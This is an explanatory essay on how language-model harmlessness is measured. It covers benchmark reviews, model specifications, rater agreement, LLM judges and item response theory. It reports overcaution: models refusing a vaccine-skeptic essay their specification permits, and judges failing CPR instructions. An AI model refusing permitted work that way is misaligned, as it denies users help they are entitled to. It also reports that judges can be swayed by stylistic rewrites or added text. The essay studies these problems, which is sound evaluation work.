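*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews language-model benchmarks of all kinds. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model screened these down to 522. From those, 29 expert reviewers selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially modified benchmark, then answered 21 questions about each paper.

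Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% had a definition of what they measured. The reviewers classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, and gave harmlessness as an example of a contested term. About 59% of all the benchmarks therefore had either a contested definition or none. Only 17.1% included any items drawn at random from a defined set of tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to get. Just over half (53.4%) came with some evidence that they measured their target.

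These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately. Alignment benchmarks, the category that includes harmlessness, made up 8.1% of the sample, so the figures mostly describe other kinds of benchmark. A contested definition is not in itself a flaw, and it is hard to avoid for an assigned criterion.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the target, measure nothing else, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items to leak into training data, compare models with proper statistics, analyse errors, and justify the test's validity. When a term has no agreed definition, Bean and colleagues suggest that designers also state what it excludes. Bean, Hafner and colleagues point out in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, an opinion piece about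 the review, that even a disputed definition of harmlessness lets other people see whether it includes their own use.

Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks is closer to the company's case. They searched conference proceedings and preprints, then coded the benchmarks in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. They describe their counts as indicative rather than precise.

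They found that 170 of the benchmarks use fixed prompts to test for known risks, and that only two are designed to find unforeseen ones. In 143, the model answers a single isolated message, so it is typical that the company's column for longer conversations is empty. Only 79 base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard, which suggests that most designers of safety tests use their own definitions.

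Among their ten recommendations, Yu and colleagues ask test designers to list the risks a test leaves out, name the harms it targets, disclose whose values decided what counts as harm, and ask affected communities whether the scenarios match their experience. They also propose weighting failures by how often people make each kind of request. In one set of published results, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 80.6% of requests for sexual content and 84.8% of requests involving violence or extremism. From a collection of real conversations, Yu and colleagues estimate that requests for sexual content make up 5.9% of use and those involving violence or extremism 0.8%. Multiplying these shares by the fraction of requests the model did not refuse gives about 11.5 and 1.2 unrefused requests per thousand. The refusal rates are similar, but the estimated exposure differs almost tenfold. This weighting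 suits a claim about how often failures happen, but it would give almost no weight to rare requests that could lead to catastrophe, such as those about nerve agents, unless the evaluator also weighted by severity.

### Developers' specifications as definitions

Some developers publish long prescriptive definitions of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Developers train models to follow these documents, and outsiders can test whether the models do. The documents contain far more detail than the company's single sentence, but the detail helps only if the clauses are consistent with each other and graders can apply them.

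In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for requests on which language models disagree. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. One request, for example, asked for an exciting story about two 14-year-old shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models answered the requests. A grader model then rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the spread of the ratings measured disagreement. Of about 300,000 requests, more than 70,000 produced substantial divergence across most of the models.

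Five of the twelve models came from OpenAI. Zhang's team had three judge models decide by majority vote whether these five complied with the Model Spec. All five failed on 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, and on 5.1% of requests where they had disagreed strongly with one another. When five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer. Some cases fit this explanation, such as requests for risky information that could serve legitimate research. The Model Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts risky information, so a full answer and a refusal each break one of its clauses.

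However, the 5.1% is not a count of contradictory clauses. All five models also refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion and gives a similar example about tobacco. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between principles here, but the models may all have broken the same clear rule. The researchers also designed every request to provoke conflict, so the rates do not apply to ordinary use.

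The judges often read the Model Spec differently. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 passed the reply because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it left out well-established science. These differences greatly affect the results. On the requests with the most disagreement among OpenAI's models, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority verdict, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough.

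*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 16 models adhered to each of 118 statements in documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using 20 prompts per statement written by GPT-4.1. With each developer's own model as the judge, Anthropic's model complied with its developer's document 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Ahmed's team selected prompts that would draw out both good and bad replies, so these figures are not compliance rates for everyday use.

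Ahmed and colleagues found that some clauses are easy to apply, such as one that limits refusals to about a sentence. Another clause requires models to help prevent imminent harm, but also to disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. When models explained how to perform CPR, the judges marked the replies as violations. Ahmed and colleagues blame the clause's wording and the judges' literal reading of it. In terms of the four levels, the judges arguably applied the systematized concept correctly, but the concept was wrong, since few people who want a model to prevent harm would want it to withhold CPR instructions.

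Many clauses cannot be tested with a single prompt. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 obligations from 11 documents, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's specifications, AI laws and financial regulations. At least two of three judge models classified 489 of them as obligations an assistant could obey or break in one reply or action. The share of such obligations was 68% for the two specifications and 25% for the financial conduct rules, many of which bind firms rather than software.

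Rhodes and Singer then withheld 88 of the 489 because testing them would have required asking models for content that providers prohibit. All but one of the 88 came from the two specifications. Withholding them is a serious failure of content validity for a harmlessness test, because it removes items about requests that a model should refuse. They expect the omission to lower the scores, since leading models seldom break such rules, but their data cannot confirm this.

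On the rules they did test, GPT-4o broke OpenAI's hard constraints in 58 of 160 replies, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of Anthropic's in 88. Several things weaken the comparison. The GPT-4o version was sixteen months older than the Model Spec version. The Claude models also broke about 19% of the hard constraints in OpenAI's document, so some of the gap comes from the document. In a smaller sample that Rhodes and Singer regraded, GPT-4o's violation rate ranged from 22.5% to 42.5% depending on the judge. The extracted rules also tended to lose their qualifications, which makes models look less compliant than they are.

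### Who may set the definition

*Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when the principles in a developer's published specification conflict or are vague, discretion passes to the annotators and training algorithms that rank a model's outputs. Part of the definition then comes from people the specification doesn't name, rather than from the developer.

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) object to how this power is distributed. Drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of oppression, they argue that popular benchmarks let a few well-funded institutions present their own standards as neutral. One of their examples is Perspective API, a tool for scoring toxic language that became the standard in much research despite its known biases. Annotators can do little to change such standards because they depend on their clients for work and must follow strict criteria. Users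 must trust scores they cannot audit, and the companies that shape the tests also profit from the results. Branford and Kraft do not think most researchers mean harm, but they call the injustice avoidable because the most powerful companies could change the system and have not done so.

They want evaluations to be local, specific to a use and repeated regularly, and they want regulators to provide places where affected people can contest the criteria. They consider public voting on websites such as Chatbot Arena insufficient because voters can only choose between answers in a fixed format, and companies use the votes to improve their own products.

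There is also a good case for having one accountable body set a clear rule. Moderators enforcing a content policy have to treat similar posts alike, which they cannot do if each applies a different definition. Röttger and colleagues argue that written guidelines create accountability because people can read, challenge and reject the belief graders are applying. If a rule has a single named author, critics also know whom to address. Scores based on many local definitions would be hard to compare, so a buyer could not use them to tell which of two models gives burglars less help.

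Rhodes and Singer suggest a limit to such authority. They decline to combine their measures into one total because they don't think writing a test entitles them to set the weights for everyone, though they argue that an organization deploying a model is entitled to set them for its own policy.

Publishing a rule only partly answers Branford and Kraft. The stalking charity can read the company's list and complain, but the company is free to ignore the complaint. Röttger's team concedes that guidelines may disregard minority beliefs if marginalized people don't help write them. But Branford and Kraft offer no evidence that participatory definitions produce more valid scores, and people who deliberate in good faith may still disagree about whether injection advice is harmful.

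One body could meet much of both demands if it maintained a single signed rule for a stated use, gave its reasons for each exclusion, and had to answer objections from the people affected before issuing a new version. The company can reasonably claim that role for its own internal tests, but its claim is much weaker if a regulator uses its score to decide which models competitors may sell.

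## Human raters and model judges who apply the definition

Once the company has a definition and a set of prompts, someone has to grade the replies. Suppose the company uses the three indicators, so a reply fails if it contains a working step, an exact quantity, or a source for a tool or material. In one prompt, a user asks how to get into a closed shop at night. The model declines but adds that anyone can buy a crowbar at a hardware shop.

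One rater passes the reply because everybody knows where to buy a crowbar. Another fails it because a hardware shop is a source for a tool, and the rule makes no exception for obvious ones. A specialist sides with the second rater and records "fail" as the gold label, the single grade the company will treat as correct. The model judge then passes the reply, perhaps because it opens with a refusal, and the company counts this as an error. If the specialist had sided with the first rater, the company would have counted the same verdict as correct.

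### Agreement between two raters

The usual first check on grading is to have two people grade the same replies independently. Raw agreement is the share of replies on which they give the same verdict, and it can look impressive when harmful replies are rare. If two raters each flag 50 of 1,000 replies as harmful, but only 15 replies are flagged by both, their raw agreement is still 93%.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
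|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| A does not flag | 35 | 915 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

They agree on 15 + 915 = 930 replies, or 93%. But two people who each flagged 50 replies at random would agree on about 90.5%, since 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Cohen's kappa (κ) expresses the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.26

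Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The low value here fits the table, in which one rater flags only 30% of the replies that the other flags.

Kappa also depends on the mix of replies. If the raters had each flagged 500 replies and still agreed on 93%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.86. A company can therefore raise its kappa by choosing a sample full of blatantly harmful replies, without its raters getting better at judging borderline ones.

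Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that Cohen's kappa applies only when the same two raters grade every item. Fleiss's kappa is suitable if the raters change but each item gets the same number of grades, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing grades and scales with several steps. Caban objects to a popular scale that labels agreement of 0.26 "fair", because its designers made it for human raters in behavioural science. Caban instead proposes an alpha of at least 0.70 for safety scoring and 0.80 for scores that decide deployment, though these thresholds are also conventions. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Caban chose the papers to cover the main kinds of failure, so the share in the whole field may differ.

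### Agreement and validity can come apart

When the company ran its judge twice on the same 400 replies, the verdicts matched on 396, which gives a kappa of about 0.93. The judge's verdicts matched the specialists' on 360, which gives a kappa of about 0.57. Only the comparison with the specialists showed that the judge was passing harmful replies that opened politely.

Human raters can share a mistake too. Two raters who know no chemistry may both pass a reply because they mistake a working synthesis step for nonsense. If the same supervisor trained them to overlook exact quantities, they will agree on that as well. Caban writes, "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Raters can also apply a bad rule perfectly. For example, if the company's list omits stalking, they may all pass replies that help with it.

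Low agreement between raters is a problem for anyone who relies on a single rater, but final grades that combine many raters' verdicts can still be accurate. Suppose half the replies are harmful under the rule, and each of 25 tired raters grades 70% of them correctly. If their errors are independent, any two raters agree on only 58% of replies, for a kappa of 0.16, but the majority verdict of the 25 is correct about 98% of the time.

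This works because the errors are independent and each reply has a correct verdict. It fails if the raters disagree about the rule. A nurse from the needle clinic and a member of the company's security staff might each be completely consistent in grading replies about injection and still disagree on most of them. A low kappa between them is a reason not to average their grades into one harmlessness score, because the average would represent neither view, but it isn't evidence that either rater is careless.

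### Raters from different groups

Studying such differences requires many grades per item and some information about the raters. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected both in *DICES Dataset* for 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 raters in the United States, aiming for equal numbers in twelve groups that combined three age bands with four racial or ethnic categories. Every rater graded every conversation, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, unfair bias, misinformation, political content and breaches of policy. The researchers then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, leaving 104.

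The groups differed in how much their members agreed with one another, but the order of the groups depended on the statistic. Latine raters had significantly higher inter-rater reliability than the others. When agreement was measured by the share of raters who chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed significantly more and multiracial raters (only 13 people) significantly less. Both statistics measure agreement within a group, and a group whose members agree closely can still be stricter or more lenient than the rest. Aroyo and colleagues cite Goyal and colleagues, who found that African American raters and LGBTQ raters gave significantly different toxicity ratings from raters in neither group.

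Most annotation projects use three to five raters per conversation. Suppose 40% of a population would call a certain reply harmful. A random panel of five would produce a majority for "harmful" about 32% of the time, while a random panel of 104 would do so less than 2% of the time. A gold label from a small panel therefore depends partly on which raters were chosen. Adding raters reduces this effect, but if they all come from one group, the label will only represent that group more precisely.

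Aroyo and colleagues don't assume that differences between raters are bias that should be removed. That approach suits a descriptive survey of what people find unsafe. When raters apply a written rule, however, older raters might fail more replies only because they read "source for a tool" more broadly, in which case the company can clarify the phrase. If they understand the rule but dislike it, mixing their grades into the score would hide their disagreement with the rule.

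### Checking a model judge against gold labels

To check a model judge, an evaluator draws a sample of replies, has people grade them, settles on a gold label for each, and runs the judge on the same replies. Two rates describe the result better than overall agreement does. Sensitivity, or the true-positive rate, is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it flags.

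The specialists failed 72 of the company's 400 replies, and the judge had flagged 32 of those, so its sensitivity was 44%. It flagged none of the 328 replies that the specialists passed, so its false-positive rate was 0%. Overall agreement was 90% even though the judge missed more than half of the harmful replies. If both rates had been good, the company could have concluded that its judge reproduces these specialists' grades on replies like these.

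Comparing a model judge with human grades is useful only if those grades are a sound standard. In their position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues doubt that they usually are. They identify four assumptions behind the popularity of model judges: that the judges can stand in for human judgement, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cheap. Support for the first assumption comes mostly from correlations with human grades. But researchers have collected those grades with vague instructions and inconsistent definitions, so a high correlation may mean only that the judge has reproduced the grades' flaws.

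One example is SummEval, a set of human grades for summaries that many researchers use to validate model judges. The human graders saw five summaries at once and rated each from 1 to 5 on fluency and other criteria, using definitions they were given. Three later papers tested model judges on the same data. One gave the judges the original definition of fluency with irrelevant material added, another gave them a new definition, and the third gave them none. The judges also graded summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales as different as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100. These differences make it hard to say what the judges' scores and the human scores have in common, even when they correlate.

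Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that judges often use their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in their instructions, and that they conflate separate criteria. Something like this may have happened in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), which compared several judges on a six-part safety rubric. The judges gave fairly similar grades to replies about violence. In one category of misuse, however, the judge Haiku marked most replies as unsafe, with the explanation that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges were not applying that rule, though it could be defended.

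The complaint that human grades are inconsistent is strongest when the criteria are poorly defined. The company can address much of it by giving the human raters and the model judge the same written rule, scale and replies to grade. The complaint is also a reason to collect better human grades, whether or not a model judge uses them.

### Replies with more than one defensible grade

Some replies have no single correct grade, even when the raters are careful. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* attributes this to ambiguity, where an item lacks the context needed to work out what the speaker meant, and vagueness, where the concept is poorly defined. The reply about safer injection may be both ambiguous and vague, because the graders cannot tell whether the person asking is a nurse, and "usable help" has no sharp boundary.

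Evaluators usually require each rater to pick one grade, then take the majority. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this "forced choice" leaves out whether a rater would also have found another grade reasonable. Suppose ten raters grade the injection reply, and six choose "pass" while four choose "fail". In one group, everyone thinks only their own grade is reasonable, so four people accept "fail". In another, five of the six who chose "pass" think "fail" would have been just as reasonable, so nine people accept it. The recorded grades are identical, but a company that blocks any reply that at least half of its raters could accept as a fail would allow this one in the first case and block it in the second.

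The proposed remedy is to collect response sets, in which each rater marks every grade they consider reasonable. An alternative is to add a third option, such as "maybe", and tell raters to choose it whenever both grades seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice grades alone are not enough to work out the response sets, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the options already cover every combination of grades a rater might want.

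They tested the consequences on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had graded for toxicity, with five commercial models as judges. By the standard measure, agreement with the majority grade, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge. But how often each judge would match the human raters' decisions about which comments to suppress depends on how many people who did not choose "toxic" would still have accepted it as reasonable. If none would, Sonnet 3.5 matched the human decisions on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would, Sonnet 3.5 matched them on 55% and Mistral Small on 84%. In the second case, the judge chosen by the standard measure performs about 34% worse than the best one available.

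The 30% was an assumption, because the dataset contains no response sets from people. The main evidence for it is that the judges' own values ranged from 4% to 44%, and the two judges that matched people best were both above 30%. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), the published version, extended the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It found that standard validation selected judges up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. Both percentages describe bad cases rather than typical ones.

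Response sets would help even a company that wants its prescriptive rule to give each reply one correct grade, because they show where the rule is unfinished. If most raters mark both grades for the crowbar reply, the company can add a sentence to the rule about obvious sources, and one grade should then be enough. If the company cannot settle the matter, someone has to choose what share of raters makes a reply count as harmful, which Guerdan and colleagues treat as a policy decision.

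### Features that should not affect the grade

A judge can also agree with gold labels on ordinary replies while relying on the wrong features. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) explains that models often apologize when they refuse an unsafe request, so a judge could usually be right just by reacting to the apology. The researchers therefore tested judges by adding apologies or citations to replies, or by making replies longer without changing their meaning.

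*Know Thy Judge* (2025) used a language model to rewrite replies in different styles, and a human annotator gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals. Model judges were more likely to pass unsafe replies rewritten as stories, but graded slightly more accurately when replies were rewritten as bullet-point lists. A company comparing a chatty model with a terse one could mistake this effect of style for a difference in harmlessness.

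*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic judges on 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals, with and without fixed text added before or after each reply. The wording of the replies themselves stayed the same. Added commentary that made no new claim reversed 2.1% of the correct verdicts by GPT-4o-mini and 1.7% of those by Llama Guard 4, a model built for moderation. Both figures are several times the rate at which these judges changed their verdicts when the researchers ran them again.

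Some additions that did make a new claim had larger effects. One addition reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts but only 0.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Taking the majority verdict of three runs lowered GPT-4o-mini's reversal rate only to 18.2%. Replacing its instructions with a stricter set, which told it to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, lowered the rate to 1.7%. The company should therefore test the exact combination of model and instructions that it uses. Zhou and colleagues also found that all eight judges agreed on just 55.5% of the unaltered replies, although one of the eight only matched keywords.

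Instructions that mean the same thing can lead a model judge to give different scores. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one set of wordings, which described the judge as a "seasoned content safety specialist", produced higher rates of harmful verdicts than two equivalent sets in all four conditions. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found, across several text-generation tasks, that judges can also give inconsistent scores when nothing has changed.

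What counts as irrelevant still depends on the rule. One criterion in the six-part rubric on which Haiku stood out is whether the reply gives enough warnings, so an added warning should improve the grade under that rubric.

### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

If the company knows how often its judge errs, it can correct the overall score without finding the individual mistakes. The judge flags some harmful replies correctly and some harmless ones by mistake, so:

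flagged rate = true-positive rate × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

Suppose a judge flags 6% of replies, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 4%. The corrected rate of harmful replies is (0.06 − 0.04) / (0.90 − 0.04), or about 2.3%. Of 10,000 replies, the judge flags 600, but only about 209 of those are harmful and the other 391 are false alarms. A judge with low error rates can be wrong about most of the replies it flags when harmless replies far outnumber harmful ones.

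The corrected rate is sensitive to the false-positive rate. It would be 3.4% if the false-positive rate were 3%, and 1.2% if it were 5%. If the judge flagged only 3% of replies while its assumed false-positive rate was 4%, the formula would give a negative number, which would mean that at least one of the inputs is wrong.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a way to account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The method tests whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit. It estimates the judge's two error rates from a small set of replies with human labels, then applies the judge to a much larger set. The model passes only if the share of replies the judge flags in the larger set is below a threshold, which the method lowers to allow for sampling error in both sets. This caps, at a chosen level such as 5%, the chance of passing a model whose true failure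 rate is over the limit.

Suppose the company wants to show that fewer than 5% of replies are harmful. It has human labels for 410 replies. The judge flagged 9 of the 10 harmful ones and 16 of the 400 harmless ones, the same 90% and 4% as before. If exactly 5% of replies were harmful, a judge with these rates would flag 0.04 + 0.86 × 0.05 = 8.3% of all replies. With 10,000 judge-graded replies, allowing for sampling error lowers the threshold for passing to about 6.5%. The judge flagged 6%, so the model passes. If the company had known the judge's error rates exactly, the threshold would have been about 7.8%. Feng and colleagues call the loss of statistical power from having to estimate those rates the "oracle gap".

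A judge is not always worth using. In this example, a model passes the test with the judge only if its flagged rate is at most 6.5%, which corresponds to a corrected rate of 2.9%. A direct test on the 410 human labels is slightly less demanding, because a model could pass with up to about 3.2% harmful replies. The company would do better to ignore its judge here, because estimating the judge's false-positive rate from 400 replies introduces about as much uncertainty as estimating the model's failure rate directly. Feng and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge is accurate enough to improve on the human labels alone.

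A judge's error rates on one model's replies may not hold for another's. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the addition that reversed 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts overall reversed 39% of its verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B, but 8% on replies from GPT-4. A company that changes the model being judged should therefore estimate the judge's error rates again.

The correction also works only if the human labels are correct. Feng and colleagues assume that every reply has one correct label, determined by the prompt and the reply. Suppose the 16 false alarms were all replies about safer injection, which the specialists had labelled harmless. If the company decides that such advice is harmful, the labelled set has 26 harmful replies, of which the judge flagged 25, and no false alarms. The judge's sensitivity is now 96% and its false-positive rate 0%, so the corrected rate rises from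 2.3% to 6.2%. The model no longer meets the 5% limit, although neither its replies nor the judge's verdicts have changed.

### Criteria that change during grading

The company may not know how it wants to treat injection advice until someone reads a few of these replies. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They built EvalGen, a tool in which a language model suggests grading criteria and writes several possible checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that best match those marks.

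When nine people who use language models in their work tried the tool, the researchers noticed that participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Even those who graded some outputs before writing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterwards and went back to change earlier grades. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen. Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before grading starts. The study was small and used a practical prompt-writing task rather than a safety test, but the crowbar reply shows how the same thing could happen with harmlessness.

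Suppose the specialist has graded 150 replies and reaches one that mentions buying petrol at a petrol station. Failing it seems absurd, so the specialist decides that a source counts only if the reader might not know it. Under the revised rule, the crowbar reply should have passed. If nobody regrades the first 150 replies, the score combines results from two definitions. A judge that follows the revised rule will also appear to make mistakes on the early replies, because their gold labels come from the old rule.

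Drift can also create a false trend. Suppose 10 of the 400 replies failed under the old rule only because they named obvious sources. If the company grades one model under that rule and its successor under the new one, and the two models give identical replies, the successor will score 2.5 percentage points higher.

When a grader reconsiders whether a program deleted a file, the new grade corrects an error. In the crowbar case, the original grade was correct under the original rule, and the specialist changed the rule. The company is entitled to change its rules, but it should make most changes on a pilot set, before the grading that counts. It can then freeze the wording, grade fresh replies under that version, and regrade the stored replies of any older model it wants to compare. Hard cases will still turn up, and the company can list them for the next version instead of changing the rule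 partway through grading. The people who revise the rule should not know which model wrote which reply, or they may excuse the kinds of failure their own model makes.

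## Whether one property stands behind the total score

Even if every grade is correct, the total can hide large differences between models. HarmBench, a widely used test of whether models refuse harmful requests, has 199 usable items that ask for something harmful directly, 99 that place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. Suppose model A reproduces the copyrighted text all 100 times and declines everything else, while model B helps with 100 of the direct requests and declines everything else. Both score 298 out of 398, or 75%, but a publisher would be right to avoid A, and someone worried about models helping people build bombs would be right to avoid B.

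If the same models declined both to explain bombs and to copy song lyrics, pairs like A and B would be rare, and the total would describe each model fairly well. To find out whether they do, an evaluator needs the grade for every item from many models.

### Item response theory

These grades form a response matrix, a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 for each pass or fail. Psychometricians analyse such tables with item response theory, which they developed for human exams. It explains the passes and failures by a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that each model has to a greater or lesser degree. The usual formula gives the probability that model i passes item j:

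P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

Here θᵢ is the model's level of the trait and bⱼ is the item's difficulty, the trait level at which a model passes half the time. On a refusal test, a blunt request for a bomb recipe is an easy item because even weakly trained models decline it. The same request inside a story about a chemistry teacher may be a harder item.

The item's discrimination, aⱼ, determines how sharply the item separates models above its difficulty from those below. For example, if two models have trait levels 0 and 1 and an item has difficulty 0.5, they pass with probabilities of 38% and 62% when the discrimination is 1, and 12% and 88% when it is 4. A program estimates every θ, a and b together by looking for values that make the observed matrix probable.

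A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that in both versions, a model with more of the trait has a higher predicted probability of success on every item. Item difficulty therefore cannot explain the results of models A and B. If A has more of the trait, it should also do better than B on the copyright items, but it fails all 100 and B passes them.

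Allowing several traits removes this restriction:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Σₖ aⱼₖ(θᵢₖ − bⱼₖ)))

Each model now has one level per trait (k), and each item has a separate discrimination for each trait. Model A can be high on refusing direct requests and low on protecting copyright. The evaluator can use the program to estimate which items go with which trait (an exploratory analysis), or assign items to named traits in advance (a confirmatory one). If the version with several traits predicts the responses much better than the version with one, one property is probably not enough to explain them.

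Even if a single trait fits the scores well, the fit does not identify that trait. If models differed only in how readily they refuse everything, a single trait would fit their scores very well. The same might be true if they differed only in how much they know about crime.

### Tests that almost every model passes

This analysis needs items that some models pass and others fail. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues used HELM Safety, a suite that averages five tests into one figure, to look for a single tendency to decline harmful requests. Four of the five datasets seemed suitable, but in three of them (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful part of XSTest) the mean pass rate across models was between 0.92 and 0.94. The researchers excluded these three as saturated, which left only HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67.

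*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation more strictly. A benchmark is saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level observed. If the scores are indistinguishable but the ceiling may be far away, the paper calls it stagnation. Saturation depends on which models are compared, so a test that cannot separate this year's leading models may still separate weaker ones.

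Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with the index e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied were saturated. That figure depends heavily on their decision to replace the number of items with its square root, which they did to stop very large tests from dominating. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 97% and 92% on the company's 400 prompts. The index is 0.61, "moderate" saturation, if the prompts count as 20, but almost zero if they count as 400. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18.3% of them remained in the same one of five saturation bands.

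A saturated harmlessness test can still be a good one. Akhtar's team notes that if the test was valid, saturation means models have solved the task. The company would want every model to decline a blunt request for a nerve agent, so it should keep that prompt as a minimum requirement even though it no longer helps to compare models.

Methods for shortening tests would tend to drop an item that every model passes. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that choosing items to suit each model reduced the number needed roughly a hundredfold on safety tests whose items vary widely in discrimination. The usual rule picks the item with the largest a²P(1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing it. This value is close to zero for an item that every model passes. A short test built this way can therefore rank models as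 the full test does while omitting crimes that the definition covers.

### The HarmBench audit

Stewart and colleagues used HELM Safety's published results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Two model judges had rated each reply on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a reply as a pass only when both gave it the top rating. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted each statistical model to the rest, and checked how well it predicted the hidden ones, repeating this with five different splits.

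Their main measure was log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the statistical model gave to what happened. Lower is better. Predicting a 50% chance of passing for every response would score 0.693, and predicting the overall pass rate of 67% for every response would score about 0.63. The last column below shows each log-loss as a typical probability (the geometric mean of p).

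| Statistical model | Traits | Log-loss on hidden responses | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty and discrimination | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| Difficulty only (Rasch) | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Difficulty, discrimination and a minimum pass rate | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Exploratory | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Direct, contextual and copyright | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
| HarmBench's seven categories of harm | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

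The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 makes the case against a single trait look stronger than it is. The model that scored 0.470 includes the Rasch model as a special case, so it should fit the training responses at least as well as the Rasch model does. It fitted them much worse, which suggests that the program failed to find good parameter values. It is fairer to compare 0.258 with 0.322, the best result for one trait. Three named traits still did better in all five splits, by 0.064 on average.

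The statistical model that scored 0.322 gives each item a minimum pass rate, however little of the trait an AI model has. This makes sense for a refusal test, since an AI model may pass because it misunderstood the request. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted similar statistical models to eight safety benchmarks. HarmBench was the only one where adding a minimum pass rate improved the fit enough to justify including it, by a standard criterion. They suggest lenient judging as a possible reason.

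The three traits are related. Levels of refusal on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785. Copyright correlates less strongly with both, at 0.451 for direct requests and 0.603 for contextual ones. Stewart and colleagues attribute the weaker link to memorization, because a model can reproduce a protected text only if it memorized the text in training. A model that didn't memorize the text therefore passes without refusing the request.

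Copyright might therefore account for the whole result, so the researchers removed the 100 copyright items and compared one trait with two on the rest. Two traits again predicted the results better in every split, but log loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. This raises the typical probability given to the actual result from about 74.6% to 75.7%. There is good evidence that copyright needs a separate score, but only modest evidence for separating direct from contextual requests. A developer could reasonably combine those two for a rough comparison.

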